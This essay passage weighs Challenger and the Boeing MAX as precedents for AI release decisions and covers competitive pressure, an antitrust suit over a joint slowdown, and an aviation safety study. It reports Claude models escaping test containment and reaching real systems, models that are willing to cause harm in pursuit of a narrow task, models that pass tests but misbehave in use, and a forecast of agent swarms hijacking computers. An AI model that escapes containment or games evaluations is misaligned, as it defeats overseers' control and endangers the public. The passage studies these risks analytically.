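Regulators grounded the MAX in the United States for 20 months, and NASA did not fly the shuttle for more than two years after Challenger. Companies can usually correct AI software much faster. OpenAI began withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within three days of finishing its rollout.

Anthropic also acted quickly after the summer's incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, describes a month of changes to the company's containment and monitoring systems, along with new practices for outside evaluators. Anthropic partly blamed the incidents on two traits it had already described in documents published with earlier models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By that account, Mythos 5 was a suspect system before AISI tested it, and tighter containment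 made the traits less dangerous without removing them.

MCAS was software too, but regulators insisted on checking the fix, which took far longer than Boeing had expected. AI companies can issue a fix in days partly because they usually don't need outside approval. A quick fix also helps only while the developer controls the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer cannot recall every copy.

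An AI company may also be able to reconstruct an incident in more detail than a crash investigator can. After four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during tests, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity. The search was broad, but Anthropic relied on Claude to find misconduct by Claude models.

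The precedents are too alarming for AI failures that do limited damage, because developers can often learn from these without killing anyone. They could be far too reassuring about the worst failures. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers that would be hard to remove, causing "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". This is one executive's forecast, and Trent suspects him of using fear as marketing. But if something like it happened, investigators might be working with damaged systems while the agents were still active.

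Barkett and colleagues argue more generally that a large AI failure might be neither recoverable nor clear enough to learn from. NASA could redesign its joint and Boeing could redesign MCAS because the accidents, though terrible, were limited. Improving safety by investigating disasters does not work if the first disaster is too large to recover from.

Governments also have less power to stop a dangerous model than to ground an aircraft. The FAA hesitated to ground the MAX in 2019, but nobody doubted that it had the authority. In June, Amodei proposed giving the US government the legal power to block dangerous AI releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described his ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

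### The argument about less careful rivals

Boeing never argued that passengers would be less safe if airlines bought the A320neo instead of the MAX, but some AI developers do make this kind of argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that if companies like his declined to develop AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian states would control it, though he also thinks rushing would be reckless. He wanted Anthropic to show that a careful company could succeed, so that others would compete on safety.

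The argument for releasing a suspect model to stay ahead of a less careful rival has some merit. Suppose holding the model back has a 25 percent chance of giving the rival the lead, and the rival's lead would raise the risk of a disaster by 2 percentage points. Holding back would then add half a percentage point of risk. Releasing the model would be safer if it added less risk than that, but if it added more, the company should wait.

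Nobody knows the real numbers, and the company estimating them would profit from one answer. Several developers could each release suspect models because they believed they were the careful one. The argument also justifies staying in the industry better than it justifies releasing a particular model, since a company can shelve a model and stay in the industry, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Challenger and the MAX cannot settle whether delaying an AI system would be dangerous. The comparison is too alarming if it leads people to assume that an AI company hurries only for money. It may also understate the risk of good intentions, because a manager who thinks a delay would endanger the world has a nobler reason to dismiss a warning than one who wants to keep a customer.

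### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

If each company is afraid to slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together. Amodei's essay of 12 September called for developers to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They alleged an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

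Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because companies that stop competing can charge more for less. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public statements, including these two. Several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement, but public praise is easier to prove than a private conversation.

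The plaintiffs also cited a July statement by senior staff at several AI companies, who wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs objected to what they called a "shortcut", in which companies replaced individual accountability with collective restraint. They did not object to a company slowing down by itself for safety, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption, though President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation.

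Even if the plaintiffs are right about the law, a developer may legally hold back a model it suspects is misaligned, so the dispute gives no company a legal excuse to release one. But the dispute does make it riskier for companies to promise each other that they will all wait, and that promise would do the most to reduce what each company loses by waiting.

Critics have other reasons to distrust a slowdown run by the companies themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race can hurt the leading company less than the companies trying to catch up. This is a good reason to have someone else set the pace, though it does not show that the current pace is safe.

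The two older cases offer little guidance on how competitors can agree to be careful. Boeing and Airbus did not need a private agreement, because regulators could impose the same safety rules on both. NASA had no domestic competitor to agree with on a slower flight rate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Aviation already had such a requirement, and the MAX showed what could happen when a regulator was slow to enforce it.

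### An aviation study that found caution

Writers choose Challenger and the MAX because they ended in disaster. So even an account of these cases without hindsight bias cannot show how often competitive pressure leads to disaster.

In a 2020 study, Will Hunt interviewed people in the aviation industry and examined how it was adopting AI and other automation, partly to see whether competition was causing a race to the bottom on safety. According to Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, Hunt found a gentle race to the top. Companies were using AI for jobs such as planning routes and predicting when parts would need maintenance, but were not giving it full control of flights, and military aviation was even more cautious.

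Airlines had thin profit margins and strong competition, so cost pressure alone could not explain the industry's caution. Hunt pointed to strict regulators, a long certification process and the enormous cost of a crash. Companies also shared an interest in public confidence. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it.

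Hunt's study is a useful correction to the idea that competition normally overwhelms safety, and to that extent the two disasters are too alarming as precedents. But the study is limited because people in an industry may describe it as more careful than it is, and because the MAX crashes had already happened under the same regulators when the study appeared. Hunt was also studying whether companies would adopt a new technology, while Boeing was trying to finish an aircraft it had already committed to.

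The differences between aviation and AI are less reassuring for AI companies than they might seem. Aviation was cautious mostly because of things its companies did not control, and AI developers do not face a certification process as long or as strict. A crash also has obvious victims and a known manufacturer. If an AI model gives someone harmful advice or quietly exceeds its instructions, the public may never connect the harm with the company that made the model.

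### What Barkett and colleagues concede

Barkett and colleagues, whose paper makes the fullest case for the comparison, acknowledge that it has several weaknesses, including the lack of a "smoking gun". Safety researchers have left AI companies, the companies have revised their policies, and models have passed tests but behaved badly in use. These events are consistent with slipping standards, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. The complete record needed to tell which is happening usually becomes available only after a disaster.

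They also accept that the theory came from physical engineering, where people can inspect a part and trace a failure back to its cause. With an AI model, it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning or just how the system normally works. They think this increases the danger, since nobody can correct a fault they cannot see. That is a sound reason for caution but not evidence that a fault exists. If invisible problems support the theory even more than visible ones do, almost nothing could count against it.

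Barkett and colleagues also concede that people in AI know far more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. AI safety is a recognised field, large developers employ safety teams, and some of the companies creating the risks are among the most prominent in warning about them. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness does not help if the organisation still rewards speed, though they admit this is hard to verify. The July incident gives their argument some support, because Anthropic had described the traits behind it in advance, but OpenAI's decision to shelve a model counts against it.

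Finally, they concede that they treat companies and governments too much alike. A company can lose customers to a rival, while a state may fear losing a war, and a secret government programme might have no outside regulator. Boeing's history is therefore a poor guide to such a programme. NASA is a closer match because it was a government agency with political promises to keep, but it launched its shuttles in public, and a presidential commission could make its managers testify after one was lost.
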